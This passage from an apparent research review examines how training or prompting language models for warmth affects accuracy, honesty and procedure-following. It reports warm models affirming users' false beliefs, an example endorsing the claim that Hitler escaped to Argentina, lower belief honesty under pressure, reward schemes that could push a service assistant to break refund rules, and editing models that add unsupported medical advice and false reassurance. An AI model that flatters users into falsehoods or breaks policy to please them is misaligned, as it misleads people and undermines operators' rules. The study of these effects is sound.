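More human graders can help. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues compared their counseling judge's scores with the average of five people's scores and got a weighted kappa of 0.76. That figure is probably a little high, because they tried five judge prompts and kept the one that agreed best. The 367 replies in the comparison also answered only 100 different questions, all about mental health.

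### Obvious and subtle differences

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found that people applied different standards to the same text but tended to agree on which replies to a question were more empathetic. The researchers therefore tested machine judges on pairs of replies.

In one case, a user who is moving has packed all the forks and can't eat their takeout. The empathetic reply calls this frustrating and tells the user not to be too hard on themselves. The non-empathetic reply is about as long and gives similar advice, but says these things happen to everyone. A third, much shorter reply only suggests chopsticks or disposable utensils. Between three and five people graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the median scores determined which reply in a pair counted as more empathetic.

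The table shows how often each method picked the same reply as people did. Each matched pair has one empathetic and one non-empathetic reply. The table lists everyday problems, like the missing forks, separately from questions with a factual answer.

| Method | Matched pairs, everyday | Matched pairs, factual | Empathetic vs. short neutral | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 71.0% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
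| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.5% | 70.0% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| Trained five-level classifier | 53.5% | 75.0% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| SocioT Warmth | 43.0% | 66.0% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

The overall figures of 78% and 80% for the two judges are averages of results from an easy test and a hard one. Across all the matched pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 57% of the time and Gemini 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of that small advantage came from the factual questions. On everyday problems, which are closer to customer complaints, GPT-4o did no better than chance.

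The human scores may be part of the problem. No participant saw more than one reply from the same case, so different people graded the two replies in a pair, and a more lenient group could reverse their ranking. Some people may also find it comforting to hear that these things happen to everyone.

Training models specifically to score empathy didn't solve the problem. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained four versions of a small model on about 45,000 human-rated texts. The best version agreed with people 78.0% of the time overall, between GPT-4o and Gemini. The five-level classifier in the table was the best on matched pairs, but at 60.7% it was only one percentage point ahead of Gemini.

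### What the 31% figure means for the Oxford study

SocioT Warmth, the method that did so badly, is also the main warmth measure in the Oxford study. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, devised it to work without a rubric. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, calculates how likely a text is to follow a phrase such as "The friend said" compared with one such as "The stranger said":

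**Warmth = log (probability after friend, lover, mentor or idol / probability after stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator)**

To validate the measure, four students labeled 60 model outputs and 60 web texts as warm or cold. They agreed moderately well, and the texts they called warm had higher average scores. This supports using the measure to compare averages over many varied texts, and more weakly to choose between two similar replies.

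Ibrahim and colleagues used SocioT Warmth to score replies to 1,500 prompts at several points in training, so they could see how warm each model had become and decide which version to test. As a check that didn't depend on SocioT Warmth, they also asked people to rate the outputs, and the people found the warmth-trained models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

The 31% result is low mainly because of the short neutral replies. On matched pairs, SocioT Warmth agreed with people 50.7% of the time, about the same as chance. On the other pairs it agreed only 11.7% of the time, which is too far below chance to be guessing and suggests a strong preference for short text. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tried a few handwritten replies, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a long sympathetic reply ending with an offer to listen scored 0.091.

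This preference probably mattered less in the Oxford study. As Cheng and colleagues designed it, SocioT Warmth uses only the first 300 characters of a text. Both replies in the takeout case are shorter than that, at 291 characters for the empathetic one and 105 for the neutral one, so the limit doesn't reduce their difference in length. In the Oxford accuracy tests, the warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877. Cutting such replies to 300 characters would remove most of the difference in length, but the score would then depend on how each reply opens.

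The 31% figure also measures agreement about empathy, and a reply can be warm without being empathetic. That figure is a good reason not to use SocioT Warmth as an empathy score or to rely on small differences in it. It doesn't show that the Oxford models failed to become warmer, and it doesn't cast doubt on their error rates, which a separate judge scored against known answers.

### Length, overall impressions and family preference

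Machine judges may have the opposite bias and favor long replies. In the comparison with short neutral replies, the empathetic reply was also the longer one, so a judge that always picked the longer reply would have scored almost perfectly. Matching the lengths, as Shi, Mehreen and colleagues did in their other pairs, is the clearest way to tell whether a judge is responding to empathy or to length.

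A judge's overall impression of a reply can also affect the score it gives on every dimension, which may be why *SAGE*'s five chat dimensions all track the total with an R² above 0.9. Some correlation is expected because each dimension is part of the total, but if the five varied independently and by equal amounts, R² would be only about 0.11 to 0.30. The scores therefore do rise together, either because strong models are better at everything or because the judges don't separate the dimensions.

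Researchers could test whether a judge can tell warmth from procedural rigor by asking it about one dimension at a time and including replies that are good on one and bad on the other, such as a warm reply that mishandles a refund. Judges can separate qualities when the difference is large. For example, the judge that Huang and colleagues used scored GPT-5 well below GPT-4.1 on advice restraint but only slightly below it overall.

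Judges may also favor models from their own family, as the Qwen judges in *SAGE*'s side experiment did. In ServiceBench, GPT-5 was both the main judge and one of the assistants. Averaged over the three kinds of justice, it gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3.65 and itself 3.58, so any bias toward itself was too weak to put it first. Such a bias could still have affected close results, such as GPT-5's narrow lead on procedural justice.

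Ng and colleagues checked the rankings with three more judges: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. All three were also among the assistants, so each could have favored itself. A stricter check would discard every score that a judge gave to a model from its own family.

### Which uneven profiles hold up

A judge that is often wrong about single replies can still rank models correctly, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose one model is always slightly more empathetic than another, and the judge picks the right reply in 60% of pairs. After 100 pairs, the judge would favor the right model about 97% of the time. Biases don't cancel out, so more conversations only make a biased ranking look more certain.

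Large score gaps in *SAGE* are more believable than small ones, and the order of models with nearly equal chat scores means little. MiniMax-M2.1's wide lead over DeepSeek-R1 on chat is unlikely to be noise, and reply length doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's low score. The evidence that GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B are cold is weaker, because both wrote very short messages, which may have lowered their scores.

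The evidence against a general conflict between rigor and warmth is strongest where a program scored how well the assistant followed procedure, as in the tests by Deng and colleagues. This prevents a judge's overall impression from raising both the rigor and warmth scores, which could happen in the benchmark by Laskar and colleagues.

A judge's preference for models from its own family matters less when a model is compared with itself, so the gains from written procedures in ServiceBench look fairly solid, unless the procedures also made the replies longer. Findings of no difference need more caution because a judge that misses subtle differences in empathy could miss a small loss. The experiments that switched reasoning on and off are therefore evidence against a large loss of empathy, but they can't rule out a small one.

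## Training experiments that make models warmer

Two research teams have trained models to sound warmer and measured what else changed, but they disagree about what caused the changes. Ibrahim and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, found that the warmer models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found similar losses after training that didn't change the tone, and they attribute the losses to the training data. Both may be partly right, because further training can make a small model less accurate whatever its tone, and warm training also seems to make models more willing to go along with false claims.

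### How the Oxford team made models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They sampled evenly from six kinds of request, including factual questions, coding and advice, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping the meaning and the facts.

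The team fine-tuned five 2024 models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so they tested each model after two passes. The models gave free-text answers to 500 questions from each of three tests and 125 from a fourth.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
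|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, gives the example of a user who believes that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he died in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history and said that declassified documents supported the claim that he escaped.

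Warm training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points, adjusted for differences between tests and models. The average relative increase was much larger, at 60.3%, because the original models made few errors on some tests.

The press release blurs these two measures when it reports 10 to 30 percent more mistakes. The paper gives that range in percentage points, and the range describes the worse cases rather than the average. In the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, the rise reached 10 points in only about a third of the combinations of model and question wording.

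### Sad users and mistaken users

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The team describes the warm models as about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, again a relative figure.

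The models vary widely around these averages. The table shows each warm model's rise in error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the preprint's four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Mistaken user | Sad and mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Llama-70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
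| Llama-8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |

Users' sadness made the gap much wider for three models but narrower for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so it isn't a general weakness of warm models. Users' mistakes were a more consistent problem, with a gap of at least 4 points in every model. In the boots case, an upset customer who insisted that the 30 days run from the day she opened the box would be both sad and mistaken.

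### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning for any style can damage a model, so the Oxford team checked for general damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and math problems (GSM8K), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

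In the most important check, the team trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This suggests that the conversations themselves did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

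The cold controls aren't neutral, though. On plain questions, cold training made Llama-70B about 7 points more accurate, so learning to answer directly may bring a benefit that hides some harm caused by the training data. The cold version of GPT-4o also needed a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the model less. A model trained on the original ChatGPT replies would have been a better baseline, but the Oxford study doesn't include one.

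The team may also have exaggerated some losses by leaving refusals out of the error rates in every test except the disinformation one. In the preprint, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version refused only 50. The warm model therefore answered some questions that the original refused, and these may have been hard ones. Refusals can't explain the large losses in Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small, which rarely refused medical questions in either version.

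Asking for warmth only in the system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than training. On plain questions, the warm prompt made Qwen-32B about 4 points less accurate and Llama-70B about 4 points more accurate. When users were mistaken, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

### Training on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added the missing baseline. They assembled 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions of them:

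- **No-tone** keeps ChatGPT's original replies.
- **Warm** rewrites every reply using the Oxford team's warmth instructions.
- **Adaptive** rewrites each reply in a tone that suits the request. The tone is direct for facts, math and code, firm for correcting a user's mistake, professional for refusals and for subjects such as medicine and law, and warm for personal or emotional requests.

They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, and a Qwen3-8B model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, called DeepSeek below) on each version. One of their 11 tests, MASK, pressures a model to say something false, for example by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. The test checks whether the response contradicts the belief the model states without pressure. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues call this "belief honesty".

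The table shows the change after training, in percentage points. The factual score is an average of TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, which the Oxford team also used.

| Test | Model | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Factual | Qwen | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| Factual | DeepSeek | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Math (GSM8K) | Llama | −14 | +2 | −9 |
| Math (GSM8K) | Qwen | +1 | −3 | +8 |
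| Math (GSM8K) | DeepSeek | −27 | −23 | −17 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | Llama | −16 | −8 | +20 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | Qwen | +32 | +34 | +37 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | DeepSeek | −26 | −11 | +4 |

Averaged over the three models, factual scores fell by 5.9 points after warm training and 6.3 after no-tone training. Warmth therefore wasn't needed to produce a loss of that size, though the warm result alone would have looked like a repeat of the Oxford finding. Across the tests other than empathy, the warm version scored higher than the no-tone version in 16 of 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in three.

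Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the examples a model trains on and the tasks it is later given. ShareGPT consists largely of long, wandering chats, while most of the tests consist of a single question with a definite answer, so a model that adapts to the chats may get worse at the tests.

The math results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% on GSM8K before any training, while the Oxford team measured 77.1% for the same model on the same test. The Oxford team had the model work through each problem in writing, while Shi, Mehreen and colleagues asked for just a number in a fixed format. The 14-point fall may therefore reflect a change in how the model formats its answers more than a loss of mathematical ability.

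The no-tone version may also differ from the others in more than tone. Its replies came straight from ChatGPT, and a rewriting model may have tidied up the warm and adaptive ones.

### A smaller dataset matched to the tests

If a mismatch in the data causes the harm, better-matched data should reduce it. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues therefore built 4,803 examples in areas their tests cover, such as math, logic, medicine, safety and emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each prompt, a warm one and an adaptive one that used the tone assigned to the prompt's subject.

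| Change in percentage points | Llama, warm | Llama, adaptive | Qwen, warm | Qwen, adaptive | DeepSeek, warm | DeepSeek, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1 | +2 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | +1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| MedQA | 0 | −4 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| MASK | −23 | −8 | −9 | +20 | −13 | −6 |

The factual and math scores hardly changed, even when every reply was warm, but belief honesty fell in all three warm models. MASK, the test of belief honesty, has only 125 questions, so Qwen's 9-point fall could easily be chance. Llama's 23-point fall is too large for that, and a fall in all three models is also less likely to be chance.

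The adaptive models ended up 15, 29 and 7 points more honest than the warm ones. Adaptive training also beat warm training on MASK for all three models in the larger ShareGPT experiment. The warm and adaptive versions were trained on the same prompts, so a mismatch between the prompts and the tests can't explain these differences. This is the study's best evidence that uniform warmth itself reduces honesty, although the paper is titled *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*.

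The comparison doesn't isolate tone perfectly, because about 15% of the adaptive examples are firm replies to prompts about sycophancy. These may teach a model when to disagree as well as what tone to use.

The small losses on the other tests don't prove that matching the data solved the problem. The new dataset was only 30% as large as the ShareGPT one, so the models had less training and less opportunity to forget. Many examples also came from the tests' own training sets, so the models got relevant practice. Training on 4,803 random ShareGPT conversations would have separated the effect of the amount of data from that of its content. The experiment also lacked a no-tone version, the control that Shi, Mehreen and colleagues say the Oxford study needed.

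The models may also have lost less because they gained less warmth. On a five-point machine-judged test of counseling replies, warm ShareGPT training raised Llama's empathy score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Training on the matched data raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's score by 0.39. This training still had some effect on tone, since the researchers' other empathy evaluators usually rated the warm models most empathetic.

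### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in the controls, the amount of training, the size of the models and the form of the tests.

| | Oxford | Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, ShareGPT | Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Warm, cold | No-tone, warm, adaptive | Warm, adaptive |
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass | 4,803 examples, one pass |
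| Model size | 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | About 8 billion | About 8 billion |
| MedQA and TruthfulQA | Free text | Multiple choice | Multiple choice |

The ShareGPT experiment trained each model on about five times as many conversations as the Oxford experiment did, counting repeats, and used twice the learning rate that the Oxford team used for its open models. Heavier training is more likely to overwrite what a model already knows, which could explain why even no-tone training did so much damage.

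It may also be that small models lose accuracy from almost any further training, while larger ones lose it mainly when the training is warm. This would fit both teams' results. Llama-8B was the only Oxford model to lose general knowledge, and the models that kept their accuracy after cold training were all much larger. But neither team trained a large model on the original replies or a small one on cold replies.

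The tests differ most in how they measure agreement with the user. In the Oxford test, users held false beliefs about facts. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues measured sycophancy with opinion questions about philosophy, language research and politics. Their original models already chose the user's side at least 93% of the time, which left little room for the scores to get worse, so their results can't contradict the Oxford finding about false beliefs.

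Multiple-choice questions could also miss a problem that shows up in free text, because a warm model that has to choose A or B can't give a soothing answer that leaves a falsehood uncorrected. The Oxford models mostly kept their MMLU scores while making more errors in free text.

### Opposite results for emotional messages

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also built EmoFact, a test of how emotional messages affect accuracy. It consists of 1,664 questions from ten of their tests, with a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence added before or after each one. They ran it on the original Llama and DeepSeek models and on the versions trained on the matched data.

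Emotional sentences raised belief honesty in all six models, by 5 to 24 points, but lowered medical reasoning accuracy in five of them. The original Llama dropped from 43% to 29% accuracy and sometimes referred the user to crisis support without answering the medical question.

These results may be compatible with the Oxford finding that sadness makes warm models less accurate, because the honesty test requires the model to write a falsehood, while the Oxford tests require a true answer. A model that drops the task to respond to a user's distress would probably score as more honest if the task was to write propaganda, and less accurate if it was to answer a medical question.

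The effect of the emotional sentence depended on its position, which supports this explanation. When it came after the request, the original Llama became 24 points more honest and 26 points less accurate in medical reasoning, but when it came before, both scores changed by only 1 point. A customer who mentions her father's illness at the end of her message might therefore get a different answer from one who mentions it at the start.

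The conflicting results on factual questions are harder to explain. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, emotional sentences lowered the warm models' scores by only about 1 point more than the originals'. In the Oxford study, sadness widened the gap between the warm and original Llama-8B from 0.25 to 12.96 points. The free-text answers and the different training data are the more likely reasons. Placement doesn't explain the difference, because the Oxford study put the emotional remark before the question, where it had little effect on Llama in EmoFact.

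### Prompts that ask for warmth or accuracy

A company that can't retrain its model can still change the prompt. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares four of those prompts, with empathy on a five-point scale and the other scores in percent.

| Model and prompt | Empathy | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MASK | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
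| GPT-4o-mini, no emotional language | 3.67 | 91.5 | 82.0 | 12.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, extreme empathy | 4.73 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Oxford warmth prompt | 4.34 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 3.79 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Llama, no emotional language | 3.47 | 39.0 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama, extreme empathy | 4.69 | 39.0 | 67.7 | 48.0 | 51.6 |
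| Llama, Oxford warmth prompt | 4.67 | 64.6 | 57.9 | 38.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama, accuracy first | 3.78 | 45.3 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 58.6 |

The Oxford warmth prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's math score but greatly improved Llama's. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed prompt happened to help Llama, the weaker model, organize its reasoning. The same prompt cut Llama's medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%.

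The accuracy-first prompt told the model to be correct above all and warm where appropriate. Compared with the prompt that banned emotional language, it improved empathy, truthfulness, belief honesty and medical knowledge in both models, so a little more warmth didn't have to reduce accuracy. However, the gain in empathy was small, and a prompt that bans emotional language is a weak baseline. The extreme-empathy prompt scored about 0.9 points higher on empathy but did worse on TruthfulQA, MASK and MedQA.

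Newer models show a related tension between accuracy and warmth. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that by default they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed significantly more often to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately. These failures still rose in two of the four models that were explicitly allowed to be warm.

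### Reinforcement learning for empathy

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic. In their method, PERM, a machine judge supplies most of the reward. The model's counseling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its math score stayed the same, but its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its belief honesty score fell from 26% to 20%.

This is fairly weak evidence that rewarding empathy harms accuracy. It comes from a single run with no comparison model trained on a different reward, and the honesty score fell by only seven or eight questions.

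PERM may also not have made the model much more empathetic. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* compared several methods on the same base model, using simulated conversations with people who needed support. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the original model scored 9.14 out of 100 and the PERM version scored 9.57. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the PERM version scored lower.

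A more effective method seems to have had modest side effects. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user update an emotion score after every reply, and rewarded the model according to the final score. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. The model largely kept its math and coding ability, but their tests of general ability didn't cover factual recall or belief honesty, both of which had declined in the PERM model.

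The emotion reward would be risky in customer service. The customer with the late boots would probably feel best after an $80 refund, so training only on her final mood would encourage the assistant to break the rule. Wang and colleagues give no reward when a model that should write out its thinking uses the wrong format. A company could likewise withhold the reward whenever an action violates its policy.

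### What this means for following procedures

Neither of the two main studies tested whether a warm model follows an SOP or uses tools correctly. Their results on facts and honesty may not carry over directly, because a service assistant reads most of its rules in the prompt rather than recalling them from training. A model that has become worse at trivia could still read a 30-day return limit in its prompt.

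Agreement with false claims is more worrying, because customers often have a stake in a particular version of the facts, such as when a package arrived or what an earlier agent promised. The Oxford results suggest that a model trained to be warm would accept false claims like these more often, especially if it relied on the customer's account over the company's records. The belief-honesty results from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues suggest the same.

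Distribution shift could also make a model worse at following procedures in ways that general tests wouldn't reveal. If a company trained a small model only on friendly messages with no tool calls, the model might get worse at calling tools. The training by Ng and colleagues used whole conversations in which assistants had handled complaints well, and it improved both personal treatment and process. Warm examples may do less harm if they also include the necessary questions and refusals.

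A direct test would train the same model on three versions of a company's service transcripts, one with the original wording, one warmer and one colder, all with identical tool calls. It would then give the three models the same cases, including upset customers who are wrong about the facts, and count unauthorized refunds and skipped checks. If these errors increased by a similar amount in all three models, that would suggest the training data was the cause, whereas a larger increase in only the warm model would suggest it was the tone.

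## Systems that separate facts from tone

To keep a request for warmth from making a model's answers less accurate, a company can split the job into two stages. The first settles the facts and the action, and the second rewrites the message in a kinder tone under an instruction to change nothing else. In tests so far, this usually made replies more empathetic and kept most of the facts, but the second stage often changed more than the tone.

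### The late refund in two stages

In the boots case, the first stage looks up the order, finds that the customer is writing on day 32 and applies the 30-day rule. It issues no refund and writes a plain draft:

"The 30-day return period ended on Tuesday. I can't refund the boots. A supervisor can review the case."

The second stage receives the conversation and the draft. It picks up that the customer is upset about her father and rewrites the message:

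"I'm sorry about your father, and I can see how you missed the deadline. The 30-day return period ended on Tuesday, so I can't refund the boots, but a supervisor can review the case."

If the second stage has no access to tools, it can't issue a refund, however sympathetic its wording. This protects the shop's records, but the customer could still get a misleading message. The warm refusal quoted earlier for this case would break the instruction, because it offers a review "today" when the draft gives no time.

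The split also assumes that the customer's mood affects only the wording. In *SAGE*'s telecom procedure, the mood can change the action, so the first stage would have to judge the mood too.

### A test with a visitor guide

Kim and colleagues built a two-stage system for a robot that guides visitors around a Korean research institute. They first trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one on replies that mainly gave facts and the other on replies that mainly gave emotional support. Each copy improved mostly on the kind of reply it was trained on.

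The researchers take this as evidence that a single stage has trouble serving both aims. The evidence is fairly weak, because a model trained on one kind of reply would probably specialize in it anyway. Both copies also improved a little on the other kind, and a third copy trained on all the replies was more balanced.

The two-stage system uses four prompts in sequence. The first identifies what the user wants and what constraints the answer must meet. The second determines whether to search the institute's documents, and the third produces a factual draft. The fourth labels the user's emotion, its intensity and how much empathy the reply needs, then rewrites only the draft's emotional expression. If the user needs little empathy, it can leave the draft unchanged.

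GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (agreement with a reference answer) and on the two empathy measures described earlier, reflection (depth) and alignment (fit).

| Model and version | Faithfulness | Reflection | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, ordinary reply | 3.645 | 2.947 | 4.424 |
| With interpretation and document search | 3.882 | 2.891 | 4.250 |
| Full system, facts then empathy | 3.856 | 3.859 | 4.468 |
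| Full system, empathy then facts | 3.899 | 3.614 | 4.477 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reply | 3.341 | 2.673 | 4.215 |
| With interpretation and document search | 3.716 | 2.365 | 3.918 |
| Full system, facts then empathy | 3.769 | 2.790 | 4.129 |
| Full system, empathy then facts | 3.801 | 2.743 | 4.183 |

EXAONE became more faithful and much more reflective when the facts came first. The gain in faithfulness came from interpreting the question and searching the documents. Adding the empathy stage then lowered faithfulness very slightly, from 3.882 to 3.856, but this is still a good result for the design because reflection rose by almost a full point at that step.

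Qwen's results are weaker. Interpretation and document search made its replies less reflective, and the empathy stage only slightly more than made up for this loss, for a total gain of 0.117. A gain that small is weak evidence of improvement because the judge agrees only moderately with people.

Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters also gained about 0.2 points on reflection and, on average, somewhat more on faithfulness. Alignment fell by about 0.1 in both Llama models and in Qwen, and improved only in the fourth model. The system made replies engage more with emotion, but usually didn't make them fit the user's emotion better.

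None of the versions combined the emotion analysis with the document search in a single prompt. The results therefore don't show whether the second stage was necessary, or whether the same information would have helped a model that wrote its reply in one step.

### Why the last stage has the most influence

The last stage writes every word the user reads, so anything from the earlier stage survives only if the last one keeps it. The inputs matter too. In the facts-first version, the two stages work from different material:

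- **Draft:** the conversation, the interpretation of the request and the retrieved documents.
- **Final reply:** the conversation, the interpretation and the draft.

The empathy stage doesn't receive the documents, so it can't check its wording against them. If the draft in the boots case left out the rule on exceptions, the empathy stage couldn't verify that "we can usually be flexible" was true.

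Kim and colleagues found that faithfulness was higher when the factual stage came last, and reflection was higher when the empathy stage came last. They suggest putting empathy last for complaints and facts last for technical support or regulatory guidance. The order changed faithfulness by only 0.03 to 0.04 points, but EXAONE's reflection score was 0.245 points higher with empathy last. Alignment doesn't fit the pattern, since both models scored slightly higher on it when the factual stage came last.

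### Editing doctors' replies

In health care, a doctor can write the first-stage reply. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) had four models edit doctors' replies to sound more empathetic. The original replies averaged 66 words and answered 163 messages from patients who had had prostate cancer surgery.

To check the edits, Gemini 2.5 Flash split both versions of each reply into medical facts. One score is the share of the original facts that the edited version keeps, and the other is the share of the edited version's facts that the original supports. The draft in the boots case contains three facts: the deadline, the refusal and the possible review. An edit that kept all three and added a fourth, "today", would score 100% on the first measure and 75% on the second.

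| Editing model | Original facts kept | Facts in the edit without support in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 79.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.7% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 23.3% |

These models had a simple instruction to add empathy and preserve the meaning. The losses are probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, because two researchers who checked the Llama edits confirmed only 139 of the 191 facts marked as missing and 219 of the 262 marked as added. Gemini's lead is also somewhat uncertain, because Gemini did the automated checking.

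Two urologists reviewed the Llama edits without seeing the automatic scores. They flagged 32 of the 163 for possible fabrications or inaccuracies. The most common problem, in 13 replies, was a follow-up recommendation that the doctor hadn't made. Two replies gave false reassurance. These additions can sound caring, which makes them easy to miss in a check for tone.

Luo and colleagues then wrote stricter rules. The editor could not add medical facts, advice or next steps, could not offer false reassurance, and had to keep the reply about the same length. They tested these rules on the 14 questions that didn't require the patient's records, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

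| Method | Doctor's facts kept | Facts supported by the doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Editing under strict rules | 93–99% | 93% |
| Editing under the simple instruction | 84–95% | 89–92% |
| Writing a new reply | 27–39% | About 40% |

The ranges come from two ways of averaging. The lower figure for facts kept gives every reply equal weight, and the higher one gives every fact equal weight.

The new replies score very poorly here, but the comparison is unfair because the model that wrote them never saw the doctor's reply and could include the doctor's facts only by arriving at them independently. A low score means that the model's reply differed from the doctor's, and some of what the model wrote may have been medically sound. A better comparison would give a model the doctor's decision as a list of facts and ask it to write the whole message. The result for strict editing is more informative,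 though 14 questions is a very small sample.

Machine judges ranked the new replies as the most empathetic on these questions, followed by the simple edits, the strict edits and the doctors' originals. Across all 163 messages, the judges preferred the strictly edited version to the doctor's original in more than 90% of comparisons.

Stronger requests for empathy made Gemini's edits less factual. When the researchers changed "empathic" to "high empathic" and then "extreme empathic," the share of supported facts in the edits fell from 91% to 80% and then 78%. The share of original facts kept stayed about the same, so the drop came mostly from unsupported claims that Gemini added.

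Most of the models' edits were also less reliable when the original reply was short. In Mistral's edits, the original supported 65% of the facts when the doctor's reply was short and 88% when it was long. Luo and colleagues suggest that models expand short replies as if they were incomplete. Refund refusals are usually short, so a shop's tone stage may be especially likely to pad them.

Patients and experts can also disagree about whether a rewrite is an improvement. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026), five models rewrote expert answers from US government health websites. Patients' average trust ratings rose from 2.5 for the originals to at least 4.5 for the rewrites. Experts rated the originals 5 for accuracy and the rewrites from four of the five models between 4 and 4.5, a drop that a company relying on satisfaction ratings would miss.

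### Controlling the procedure outside the prompt

The first stage also has to choose the right step, and a company doesn't have to leave that choice entirely to the model. *Beyond IVR* introduces JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecom services, and uses it to compare two designs.

In the static design, the model receives the whole procedure in one long prompt, with rules such as "if the identity check succeeds, continue to the credit check." In the dynamic design, it receives only the current step and the tools for that step. After each tool call, an ordinary program reads the result, selects the next step and replaces the instructions. The model can't jump ahead to loan approval because it doesn't yet have the approval tool.

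A conversation scores 0 if the assistant misses a required tool call, makes an extra one, or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of values it entered correctly. All four models date from 2024.

| Model | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
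| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

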